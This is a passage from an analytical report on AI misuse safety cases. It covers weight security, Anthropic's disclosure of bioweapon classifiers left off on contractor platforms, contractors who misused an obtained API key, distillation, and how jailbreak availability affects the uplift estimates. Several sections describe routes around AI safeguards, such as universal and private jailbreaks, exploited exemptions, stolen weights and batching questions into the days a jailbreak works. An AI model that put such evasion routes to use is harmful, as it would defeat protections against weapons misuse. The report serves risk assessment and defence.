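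RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, so they understate the danger if many groups try. If ten independent groups each had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 40%. RAND also gives reasons to think its scores may be too low. The security officials it interviewed said that most of the advanced attacks they knew of never became public, so a count of publicly reported attacks would miss them. The experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers and methods outside ordinary computer security, such as break-ins and espionage. They largely agreed that insiders are a serious risk.

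Several of the 38 methods correspond to assumptions in C3. They include misconfigured systems, extra copies of the weights with weaker protection, alternative ways of logging in, exposed credentials, suppliers with access to information, and getting an accomplice hired. But RAND rated these as ways to steal or copy a model. It excluded misuse of legitimate access from its study, so even SL5 would mainly support the assumption about weights. A company could protect its weights from foreign intelligence services and still have a contractor platform with no classifiers.

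### What developers claim, and what Europe asks

*Security*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, notes that developers do not publicly state which of RAND's levels they have reached. Anthropic comes close by saying which attackers it tries to stop. In its first Risk Report (February 2026), Anthropic says its AI Safety Level 3 protections are designed against most non-state attackers, including criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, and sophisticated insiders, meaning people who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights.

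This resembles SL3 on RAND's scale, except that it excludes the more dangerous insiders. It also undermines the judgement Clymer and colleagues offer in support of C3, because Anthropic names outsiders it could not reliably stop. The company says no frontier model developer can currently withstand states using novel chains of attacks. According to thezvi, its policy recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to SL4.

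The February report lists ten controls. One limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, which works because the weights of a large model take up terabytes. At an illustrative limit of 10 megabytes per second, a two-terabyte file would take more than two days to copy out, and monitoring might catch the transfer in that time. Another requires a second employee to approve any request for access to the weights. Others allow only approved software on employees' computers, make privileged users log in again every hour, and reject sensitive operations from unapproved network locations even when the credentials are valid. The August report also lists ten controls, but Anthropic blacked out the caveats on six of them without saying which six. There may be good security reasons for this, but outsiders cannot tell how much protection the controls provide.

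The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI leaves the level of security to the developer. A developer that signs it must state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including insiders, outsiders who do not work for a state, and any others it should expect given what its models can do. It must then adopt measures that meet this goal and maintain them until it publishes or securely deletes the weights. The developer must therefore state part of what C3 assumes, but the Code does not set a maximum for q or require anyone to estimate it.

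### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic disclosed a major failure of C3 in its second report, *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August. The details here come from The Next Web's, thezvi's and the security blogger's accounts of the 186-page report.

The failure concerned human feedback platforms, where people employed by outside companies talk to models and rate the answers for Anthropic to use in training. From May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with its stricter biological safeguards, until April 2026, the classifiers that block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from these platforms. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the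 models.

A single flag, a setting attached to the traffic that Anthropic intended only for internal use, caused both failures. It turned off the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged.

Anthropic relied on its vendors to vet the contractors. It says many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the two kinds of weapons-builder it plans for. In a footnote to the report, it concedes that before April 2026 a dangerous person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors, for example as a red-teamer. q can therefore be much larger than a route's share of traffic.

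Red-teaming Anthropic's public products would not have revealed any of this, but the much simpler check of counting flags separately for each route might have. If the classifiers would have mistakenly flagged 0.1% of ordinary exchanges, this traffic should have produced about 400 flags a day, or 133,000 over the whole period. A count of zero would have shown a developer that something was wrong. A developer with a complete list of routes could also have sent a harmless test request through each one every day, using a request that the classifiers ought to block, and checked that they blocked it.

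### The later review

After Anthropic discovered the gap, it had its Claude Sonnet 5 model search everything the contractors had written for signs of harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, and 378 came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations on topics with both peaceful and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

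Anthropic concludes that the gap very probably did not increase real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short and it believes serious help with a weapon takes repeated interaction over weeks. The review suggests that widespread, obvious misuse is unlikely, but it is weaker evidence against misuse by one careful person.

Misuse is particularly hard to detect in the red-teaming transcripts. Someone who took a red-teaming job in order to misuse the model would have produced transcripts like everyone else's, since the job was to ask for dangerous information. Anthropic names this route in its footnote, yet staff read only 30 of the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts. Finding nothing in a random sample of 30 is compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 34 concerning transcripts among the 378. Even someone who read all 378 would have trouble telling a real attempt from an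 assigned one.

Short conversations are also less reassuring than they seem. The totals average about 2,700 exchanges per person, so a contractor could have spread a project over many brief conversations. Anthropic makes the same point when it argues for keeping customers' data longer. A search that judges each transcript separately could miss a pattern across them.

Anthropic also says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it does not know about. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agrees that this is the right worry and adds that such mistakes tend to last a long time and affect a lot of traffic. A developer that had carefully added up its known exemptions in early 2026 would have left out the largest one, so q in the estimate must include an allowance for unknown routes.

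The February report came out while the gap was still open. It mentioned that automated screening for misuse such as bioweapons development did not cover all internal traffic, but it did not treat the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low" at the time, and has now changed its rating for that period to "low". The revision is a useful precedent because a developer raised its estimate of misuse risk in response to a security failure, even though it found no misuse.

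According to The Next Web, Anthropic published these failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps, and no competitor has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Without such disclosures, outsiders cannot tell whether the other companies have better security or have not looked for gaps.

### The contractors' API key

In April 2026 an outsider tipped off Anthropic about a second problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it to reach models outside their work. They had access for several weeks, including about two weeks of access to Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, running without biological classifiers. Anthropic shut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. The contractors did not reach the model weights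 or customer data, and thezvi reports that Anthropic reviewed the logs and considers the risk low.

The company responded within 90 minutes once it knew, but it took weeks to find out and did so only because someone told it.

In the worked example, two weeks of unguarded access would let an attacker who makes one request a day get 14 of the 60 answers without delay. The other 46 would take a day and a half each, so the project would take 83 days instead of 90, and the uplift for such attackers would be 40.2 instead of 34.7. An attacker who collected all 60 answers during those two weeks would need only 60 days, the same as without safeguards, and the uplift would be 63.6.

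### Copying a model through its answers

Even perfect control of a model's weights does not prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on the original's answers. The new model can acquire some of the original's dangerous abilities without its safeguards. In C3's terms, an attacker can use the guarded route to build an unguarded one.

The controls that protect weights do little to stop attackers from collecting transcripts of a model's outputs. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts such an attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and produces a real improvement on difficult tests in coding, hacking or biology. If each transcript contains 50 kilobytes of text, 10,000 of them come to 500 megabytes. The service exists to send text to customers, so a limit on outgoing data would not catch an amount that small.

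Anthropic's defences instead make the text less useful for training. Users see a summary of the model's reasoning, and a smaller model shortens and rewrites many of the main model's remarks between actions. To test these defences, Anthropic trained other models on transcripts from real use. The defences clearly reduced what those models gained in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. At the time of the report, the defences covered only Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as not yet highly robust against deliberate attempts to get around them. The company's threat report describes only one misuse of its Fable or Mythos class of models, a case of illicit distillation.

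Classifiers limit what a distiller can learn from a protected model because the blocked answers never reach the training data, but they don't limit a distiller with unguarded access. This is why thezvi worries more about distillation than about weapons in the case of the stolen API key. One person could have used those two weeks to collect training data for a model that many others could then use without safeguards. Most experts RAND interviewed agreed that the feasibility of such attacks on AI models was very uncertain, so a developer has little basis for estimating this part of q.

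### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. For these models, C3 is false from the day of release. The NTIA, an agency of the US Department of Commerce, notes that people who run such a model on their own computers can keep their data private, but this also limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse. RAND points out that protecting particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public.

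Open models also limit what a closed developer can achieve with its own security. Suppose someone publishes a model with which an attacker in the worked example needs 70 days, compared with 60 for the closed developer's unprotected model and 90 for its safeguarded one. Attackers who cannot get around the safeguards will use the open model. Expected harm is then 62.3 units a year even if the closed developer's security never fails. It would be 73.6 if all attackers had the closed model without safeguards. With q at 10%, the developer's security failures add only 1.1 units. The open model alone adds 52.3 units compared with a world with no capable AI assistants.

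The Code of Practice follows similar reasoning. It exempts a model from its security commitment if a more capable model has published weights. This avoids security work that would add little protection, but the exemption is sound only if the comparison covers the right capabilities. A model that scores lower overall could still be better at the one task an attacker needs.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* gives the opinion, without supporting test results, that openly available models such as GLM 5.3 are already as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. If this were true of the skills needed for an attack, guarding Mythos 5 would prevent very little harm. If open models are some months behind, good security gives society those months to prepare.

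How long that delay lasts depends partly on secrets other than the weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a follow-up to the earlier study, examines the ideas and methods that developers use to build capable models. These are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can pass on an important one in a short conversation. A limit on outgoing data can slow the theft of a two-terabyte file, but it cannot stop an employee from explaining to a competitor how to train a similar model.

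## Confidence in the estimate

The uplift calculation in the worked example gives a single figure of 34.7 units of added harm a year. That figure could be wrong because the inputs have the wrong values, the equations leave out something important, or the argument behind them rests on a false premise. Each problem needs its own remedy, and a developer who checks only the inputs can end up with a precise estimate that is still wrong because of the equations or the argument.

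Even with a perfect model, nobody could predict the year in which an attack will succeed, because that depends partly on chance. Expected harm already accounts for chance, so this unpredictability is no reason to doubt the estimate.

### Wrong inputs, wrong equations and false premises

A developer can handle uncertain inputs by giving each a range and repeating the calculation many times with values drawn from those ranges. Suppose experts see a 50% chance that attackers invest 60 days on average, and a 25% chance each of 30 and 120 days. They also see a 50% chance of ten attempts a year, and a 25% chance each of five and 20. If the two inputs are independent, the average uplift is 36.2 units. This is below a limit of 40, but there is a 31% chance that the true figure is above the limit.

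Ranges don't correct a badly chosen equation. The worked example assumes that the time people are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 60 days. If these times were spread evenly between 0 and 120 days, the mean would be the same, but nobody would persist for the 180 days an attack takes without AI. A quarter would persist for the 90 days it takes with the safeguarded assistant, so the uplift would be 50 units. A developer can look for such errors by building a second model on different assumptions and checking whether the release decision changes.

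Neither remedy would have revealed that Anthropic's classifiers were not running on contractor traffic. Using a range of estimates for how hard the safeguards were to evade would not have tested the false premise that they were running.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that the usual distinction between model and parameter uncertainty overlooks plain mistakes. They distinguish between an argument's theory, its model and its calculations. Their example of a failed model is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. Their examples of failed calculations include a Mars spacecraft lost in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric. The wrong curve in Clymer and colleagues' printed formula is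 also a calculation mistake. The best protection against such mistakes is to have someone else repeat the calculation independently.

### Searching for defeaters

A defeater is a reason why part of an argument might fail. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to believe the opposite of a claim, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt it. Suppose a developer claims that a novice needs at least 30 days to get past the safeguards. If a novice gets past them in two days, that rebuts the claim. If the red team tested stricter classifiers than the ones customers use, that undercuts the claim, which might still be true but is no longer supported by the red team's results.

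In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) recommend giving the search for weaknesses to people who want the argument to fail, much as a court relies on opposing lawyers. The team that wrote the safety case first imagines that the case has failed and looks for the most likely cause. Colleagues from elsewhere in the company and then outsiders look for more weaknesses, and the team revises the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

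They also provide a checklist, which includes checking that key terms keep the same meaning throughout. In their example, "uplift" has a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than further down. The misuse safety case has a similar fault, since it sometimes limits the total risk and sometimes only the increase in risk.

Under this method, a claim counts as unsupported until the team resolves any defeater affecting it, and so does every claim that depends on it. In the misuse claim tree, an unresolved doubt about whether the test requests are representative would leave the conclusion, C0, unsupported. The team can accept a minor doubt as a residual one, but only after assessing the risk it poses.

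A team with limited time has to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Barrett and colleagues start with those that threaten the logic of the argument. They rank the rest by adding the probability that the defeater is real to the gain in confidence if it proves false, then dividing the sum by the effort needed to find out. In their example, two defeaters score 1.38 and 0.85, but the gains in confidence are only 0.08 and 0.03, so with equal weights these gains hardly affect the ranking. A team that used the score without adjusting the weights could spend weeks on defeaters that are probably real but have little effect on confidence.

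*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for the same method, says confidence should depend on the number and severity of the defeaters the team has considered and dealt with. A long list could still consist mostly of defeaters that are easy to dismiss. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore recommends recording the reasons for dismissing each defeater so that reviewers can check those reasons.

### The formula for an unsound argument

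No search can prove that it has found every defeater. Ord and colleagues show how to include the remaining doubt in a risk estimate. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, the result holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X means that the harm occurs and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

where P(X | A) is the probability of X if A is true.

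Suppose a safety case gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mass-casualty attack in a year. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance that the argument is unsound, and that the chance of an attack would then be 1 in 100. The total is

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000595,

or about 6 in 10,000. That is six times the figure in the safety case, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The next table keeps the same doubts and changes only the argument's result.

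| Risk if the argument is sound | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 14.5 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.1 in 10,000 |
| Zero | 5.0 in 10,000 |

Doubt about the argument therefore limits how low a risk the developer can claim. Better safeguards cannot bring the total below 5 in 10,000 unless they also make the argument more reliable or reduce the harm expected if it fails. To meet Buhl and colleagues' illustrative limit of 1 in 10 million, the developer would need the chance of an unsound argument to be below 1 in 100,000, if the risk in that case is still 1 in 100.

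Few arguments are likely to be that reliable. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Retractions catch only some of the serious flaws.

They also discuss the safety report for a particle accelerator in New York State, which relied on an analysis that put the risk of one kind of global catastrophe below 2 in a billion a year. Even if each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk being estimated. The accelerator had run for five years before two researchers noticed that the report had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would have been alive to observe its destruction. The researchers' corrected estimate was even lower, less than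 1 in a trillion. The formula needs a separate probability of harm for cases where the argument is unsound, because an unsound argument can still have a true conclusion.

Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an ordinary estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. But when an argument gives a probability close to zero, almost any other value is higher. The correction matters much less when the estimate is already high, which is why security failures added so little to the uplift when the safeguards were mediocre.

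A second, independent argument lowers the floor on the risk estimate. If each argument has a 5% chance of being unsound, both are unsound in 0.25% of cases, and the floor falls from 5 to 0.25 in 10,000. But arguments can share weaknesses, as safeguards do. A developer might combine red-team results with a trial showing that novices fail at laboratory work even with an unprotected model. If the real danger comes from skilled groups, neither argument addresses it.

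### The dispute over numbers

The formula requires a value for P(A), and safety engineers disagree about whether anyone can supply a meaningful one. Barrett and colleagues tried to supply one for a small part of the cyberattack template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its system offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven components, including the evidence that monitoring would detect an attack within a day and that staff would follow the shutdown procedure.

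Multiplying illustrative confidence levels of between 60% and 90% for the components gave about 17% confidence in the claim. Adding up the doubts about each component is more cautious, because the result holds even if the components are not independent. These doubts came to 150%, which left no confidence in the claim. For 95% confidence in the claim, either method required about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues expect this to be very hard to achieve, especially for judgements about the future.

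The misuse claim tree has eleven numbered claims at the ends of its branches. If they were independent and the developer were 95% confident in each, the same arithmetic would give only 57% confidence in C0. Reaching 95% confidence in C0 would require about 99.5% confidence in each claim.

Part of the problem is how confidence is calculated. A developer who states a hidden assumption as a separate claim gets a lower score than one who leaves it out, even though stating it makes the argument easier to check. The methods came from the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who no longer recommend either for general use in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). Their new approach depends on how the claims work together, so two different kinds of evidence for the same conclusion can increase confidence in it.

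Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a report for NASA, examined twelve proposals and found that nine of them gave implausible results in some cases. In one example, lowering confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.01% lowered the calculated confidence that the system was safe only from 90.0% to 86.4%. The evidence for the proposals was also thin. Apart from appeals to mathematical theory, it consisted mainly of an experiment with 31 master's students and a survey of 21 safety experts. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques needed more validation before anyone used them to decide whether to put a critical system into service.

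Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their approach would reject an argument with such a doubtful hazard list before anyone calculated a number. In their approach, assessors must first resolve the defeaters and agree that the logic is sound. Their reply answers the counterexample, but it does not show that the resulting numbers are accurate, and it leaves the hardest judgement to the assessors.

Risk estimates can mislead whether they are expressed in words or numbers. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently. They also cite the Challenger disaster, where managers relied on numerical risk estimates despite engineers' serious concerns about seals in cold weather.

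Barrett and colleagues suggest using language models in place of the experts, so that outsiders can repeat the exercise and see the reasoning. This would not necessarily make the estimates more accurate. In the cyber-risk study by Murray and colleagues, simulated experts sometimes differed widely from human ones.

A developer does not need a precise value of P(A) to judge whether a claimed risk is credible. If the argument has a 1% to 10% chance of being unsound, and the risk when it is unsound is 1 in 100, the minimum overall risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. A claimed risk of 1 in a million is then not credible even at the low end of that range.

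### The limits of conservative estimates

Clymer and colleagues deal with uncertainty mainly by making conservative choices. This works when the developer knows which choices are conservative and the rest of the argument holds. But if a premise is false, the actual risk may exceed the estimate even when the inputs are conservative.

Doubling the inputs to an estimate doesn't protect against a route to harm that the calculation leaves out. Suppose the developer in the worked example doubles both the number of attempts and the damage per success to add a margin of safety, which raises the uplift from 34.7 to 138.8 units. If C1 is false, and a route the experts overlooked adds a 1 in 500 chance each year of an attack causing 100,000 units of harm, that route alone adds 200 units. Ord and colleagues similarly argue that extreme values and cautious model assumptions are not enough unless the estimate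 can also withstand errors in the theory, the model and the calculations.

Being too cautious about each input can greatly overstate the risk. Suppose a developer multiplies five independent inputs, each set at its 95th percentile, and that value is three times the input's median. The result is 243 times the product of the medians. If the inputs follow log-normal distributions, a common assumption, 12 times would be enough for 95% confidence. The developer could avoid the excess by using realistic ranges for the inputs and adding a safety margin once, to the final result.

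Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations could end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. Such caution would also weaken the paper's plan for responding after release, which relies on noticing when risk approaches the threshold. If exaggerated inputs put the estimate above the threshold from the start, crossing it can't serve as a warning. Staff may also learn to ignore the estimate, and managers may start asking for less cautious inputs whenever they want to release a model.

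### Why use a toy model?

Clymer and colleagues call their uplift calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They believe an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, but advise caution when a safety case depends heavily on the model's details.

The argument for using the estimate is strongest when a developer is comparing safeguards. The number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every result, so they don't affect which of two safeguard sets removes more uplift, as long as both face the same attackers. In the worked example, raising evasion time from half a day to two days per request removes the remaining uplift whether there are five attempts a year or 500. The comparison still depends on the equations and on how much time an attack takes without AI.

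The model also helps people locate their disagreements. Two experts who both call a risk "low" may assume different numbers of attackers, and they have to state those numbers to use the model. If the release decision is the same for every plausible number, they can stop arguing about the number and collect evidence on an input that matters more, such as how long attackers persist.

The argument for relying on the absolute figure is much weaker. If experts disagree by a factor of ten about the number of attempts and by another factor of ten about the damage, the result can vary by a factor of 100 even if they agree on the equations. A developer whose best estimate is only a little below the threshold therefore has a poor basis for release.

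Some critics think that writing a safety case harms clear thinking. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* discusses an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and would prefer developers to concentrate on gathering evidence. The York researchers respond that a proper safety case should bring together evidence about risk throughout a system's development. They agree, though, that a case written only to confirm a decision becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise.

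### Outside review

METR, an outside organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, reviewed the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. In that section, which did not concern misuse, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research in any field.

In its original review, METR concluded that the section did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before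 being able to fully automate it.

These faults closely match the different kinds of doubt. The first is uncertainty about an input, which a larger sample could narrow. The second, the failure to consider partial automation, is a gap in the model. The third is the miscount, which rechecking the answers would correct. If a developer responded to all three by widening its ranges, it would fix only the uncertainty about the input.

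METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by then it could also draw on its own evaluations and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. The absence of reports is weaker evidence than the evaluations, because a company that had automated some of its research might keep quiet about it.

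Anthropic gave METR some non-public material for the review. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, so it wrote a second review to cover those changes. Readers could therefore see METR's objections and how Anthropic planned to respond.

A review of a misuse safety case can miss dangers if it covers only the document. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser and still missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. Likewise, an outsider could not have found the gap in Anthropic's classifiers by checking only the reasoning in its February report, because finding it required access to the systems themselves.

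## How developers argue that residual risk is low

Developers usually state residual risk as a qualitative risk rating, which is a label, such as "low" or "very low", that assessors choose by judgement from an ordered scale. Readers can use the labels to rank two risks, but the labels have no units. Readers therefore cannot add two "very low" risks, subtract one label from another to find the uplift, or compare a label with a limit on expected deaths. They can do all of this with a calculated estimate, such as the 34.7 units in the worked example, although the estimate can be badly wrong.

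A risk label can stand for a number. The Health and Safety Executive's "broadly acceptable" does, so an inspector can dispute an operator's claim to have achieved it. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rates its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", without giving a probability or expected number of deaths for that rating.

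The phrase "very low" covers a wide range of risk. Righetti estimated that AI able to coach attackers would raise the annual chance of an epidemic by 0.9 percentage points and expected deaths by 12,000 a year. If safeguards removed 99% of that increase, the remaining added risk would be about a 1 in 11,000 chance of an epidemic each year, or 120 expected deaths a year. Many people would call that probability very low, but many would not say the same of the expected deaths.

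### Anthropic's "significant obstacles"

In May 2025 Anthropic published a safeguards report to show that its protections met its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4. Its policy required measures that make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" a model. Anthropic says a numerical target is difficult to set because there are no solid real-world statistics for calculating the risk of AI-assisted weapons. It therefore interpreted the standard as requiring it to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help people obtain and use such weapons, and to put "significant obstacles" in those paths.

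An obstacle can be significant and still leave most of the risk in place. In the worked example, evading the safeguards takes half a day per request, which delays every attacker by 30 days but removes less than half of the uplift. Clymer and colleagues would ask whether what remains is below a limit, but the two tasks do not require answering that question.

Anthropic says it interprets its commitment this way because, when it made the commitment, universal jailbreaks were widely available and almost anyone could use them. The company set out to end that. It acknowledges that others could read the policy more strictly, as requiring protection against every path to harm or safeguards that never fail. It rejects those readings because the burden would be out of proportion to the benefit. That is a fair objection to requiring perfect protection, but a limit on expected harm would not require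 it.

The report measures harm against a world in which attackers have only the tools available in 2023. This baseline is stricter than it might have been, because it prevents Anthropic from excusing its model on the grounds that a competitor's is equally capable.

### Seven routes to persistent help

The argument that the safeguards are sufficient assumes that the attacker needs dozens of answers over weeks or months and wants a weapon of the kind the classifiers cover. Anthropic believes these assumptions very probably capture most of the risk, a claim that is the report's counterpart to premise C1. It says it consulted outside experts but keeps the details of its threat models internal, so readers have to take the claim largely on trust.

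Anthropic then lists seven ways an attacker might get lasting help and explains why it considers each one rare or unlikely.

| Route | Anthropic's reason for low concern | Support in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Use a universal jailbreak that anyone can find online | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic would notice and fix them quickly | Red-team results, replayed attacks and patching tests |
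| Find a universal jailbreak alone | Bounty hunters and other jailbreakers would probably find it too | Reasoning |
| Get a private jailbreak from someone else | The seller would have to avoid everyone who might report it | Reasoning |
| Exploit a trusted customer's exemption | Anthropic vets these customers and watches for leaked keys | Description of the process |
| Steal the model weights for private use | Most attackers could not get past the security controls | Description of the controls |
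| Use a stolen copy that someone else has made available | Theft is difficult, and Anthropic would notice the copy and act | Judgement |
| Ask seemingly harmless questions that help with a weapon | The classifiers should block this tactic | Description of their purpose |

Test results are evidence mainly about the first route, which Anthropic considers the most important. For the others, the company gives reasons but no probabilities, and some of the reasons are weaker than they look. A private sale, for example, requires that a seller has a jailbreak nobody else has found, that only discreet people buy it and that the attacker is one of them. Anthropic concludes that all three are unlikely to hold together. If each condition has a 20% chance and they are independent, all three hold in 0.8% of cases. But a seller who wants the jailbreak to keep working will look for discreet buyers, and someone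 building a weapon is discreet. If the first condition still has a 20% chance but makes each of the other two 70% likely, the combined chance rises to 9.8%.

Anthropic's answer to the sixth route is that it can ask a website to remove a stolen model, but people who have already downloaded the model will keep their copies.

For the first route, Anthropic forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than 10% to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year.

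How much protection this gives depends on how attackers use those days. Suppose that in the worked example a jailbreak works on one day in ten and the safeguards are perfect on the other nine. An attacker who can use only one answer on each day the jailbreak works, and works without AI in between, needs 150 days, and the uplift is 6.5 units. An attacker who saves up questions and gets all the answers on the first day the jailbreak works waits at most ten days and finishes within 67. The uplift for such attackers is at least 55.9 units, compared with 63.6 for a model without safeguards. The forecast is therefore reassuring only if attackers have to keep coming back to the model, as Anthropic assumes.

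The 73 days could also fall in a single stretch. That would be long enough to complete the whole 60-day project in the example.

### What a jailbreak is worth to a novice

An appendix to the May 2025 report describes a small experiment with a recently discovered jailbreak. Anthropic divided 24 people with technical backgrounds but no experience in biology into three groups of eight and asked each person to draft a plan for acquiring a virus. One group could use only internet search, another had a model without safeguards, and the third had the safeguarded model and a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak for them. Participants could spend up to 16 hours over two or three days, and biosecurity specialists graded the plans.

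The people with the unprotected model did significantly better than both other groups. Those with the jailbreak showed no statistically significant advantage over those with only the internet.

The three groups correspond to the three situations in the uplift model: the unprotected assistant, no assistant and the safeguarded assistant. Participants with the tool did not have to find a jailbreak, so the trial measured the quality of the answers but not the time spent on evasion. If a jailbreak gives an attacker no more help than the internet does, it provides no uplift, even if it takes no effort to find.

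Groups of eight are too small to rule out a moderate benefit, however. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between two groups would extend about 14 points in either direction. Technical problems also made it hard for participants to access the models and the tool at first. Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day to compensate, which may have been too much or too little. An attacker with months to work could improve a poor jailbreak or look for a better one. Anthropic warns against assuming that the result applies to all jailbreaks.

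### The February 2026 Risk Report

Nine months later, with experience to compare against its expectations, Anthropic still expected a weapons project to need reliable help over months. Section 4 of the February report ranks jailbreaks by how much of the model's ability they preserve and how wide a range of dangerous questions they work on. Because of that expectation, a jailbreak that soon stops working or spoils the answers ranks low. If a single session is enough, Anthropic is focusing on the wrong jailbreaks, and it says it would have less confidence in its safeguards.

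Anthropic had not learned of any publicly known universal jailbreak since it launched its upgraded classifiers in May 2025. At the forecast rate, one could have been publicly known on 18 to 36 days in the last six months alone. Firms that Anthropic hired to search private forums had also found none, but according to the report, they may not have gained access to the places where people trade them.

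This is good evidence about the first route but weaker evidence about the next two. Bounty participants and outside red-teamers found universal jailbreaks. Anthropic took longer to fix them than it had hoped, and had fixed all but the most recent when it published the report. The May 2025 report said that simple fixes often take one to ten days, but the February report does not give the actual times. Those times matter because, in the worked example, a complete failure of the safeguards does fourteen times as much extra harm if the repair takes 30 days instead of two.

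Anthropic also changed its argument about attackers who find a jailbreak alone. In 2025 it called this unlikely because other people would find and report the same jailbreak. In 2026 it calls this plausible, but notes that extensive red-teaming finds few universal jailbreaks and that most of them seem to degrade the model's answers. It describes its testing of this degradation as limited. Many of these jailbreaks also exploit overlapping weaknesses, so a fix for a known jailbreak may block one that nobody has reported.

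Anthropic also raised its maximum bounty from $26,000 to $45,000, and more than 100 people a month were testing the classifiers. But it gave offline monitoring less priority because the results were not useful enough to act on. In 2025 it had presented this monitoring as a way to detect jailbreaks in actual use. The bounty and the outside searches can reveal what jailbreakers report or sell, but they are less likely to reveal an attacker who tells nobody, because that attacker's requests would appear only in Anthropic's own traffic.

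According to the report, one large life sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers, and a few hundred other users have them. A version for the US government also runs without requiring classifiers, on isolated networks open only to people with security clearances. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations only to individual employees who need them, rather than to everyone. It expects to grant more over time and considers misuse of an exemption "unlikely, though not implausible". A calculation that counts only novices would leave out the many exempt scientists who already have skills novices lack.

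Anthropic checks that the safeguards are in place by regularly sending identical test prompts through its own service and those of Amazon and Google, and confirming that the classifiers block the same content on all three. This tests premise C3 directly, but only for those three services. It did not cover the contractor platforms on which the classifiers had been off since May 2025.

### Trying to recompute the rating

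The February report gives its rating at the start of the overall assessment and then goes through the routes again. It states no rule for turning the evidence into a rating, and it lacks some of the inputs a reader would need to check the rating with the uplift model.

| Input | What Anthropic has published | What the calculation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | Past chemical and biological attacks by terrorists were rare | A number or range |
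| Damage per success | Figures for Covid-19, including 7 to 13 million excess deaths | An average for the attacks in question |
| Chance of success | Average scores for written plans: 25% without AI, 63% with an unprotected Claude Opus 4 | The chance that such a plan leads to a successful attack |
| Evasion cost | An average of 50 hours for the four people who beat an earlier version | A full distribution for the current safeguards |
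| Repair time | Longer than hoped | Days |
| Unprotected access | Numbers of exempt users | The chance that an attacker gets such access |
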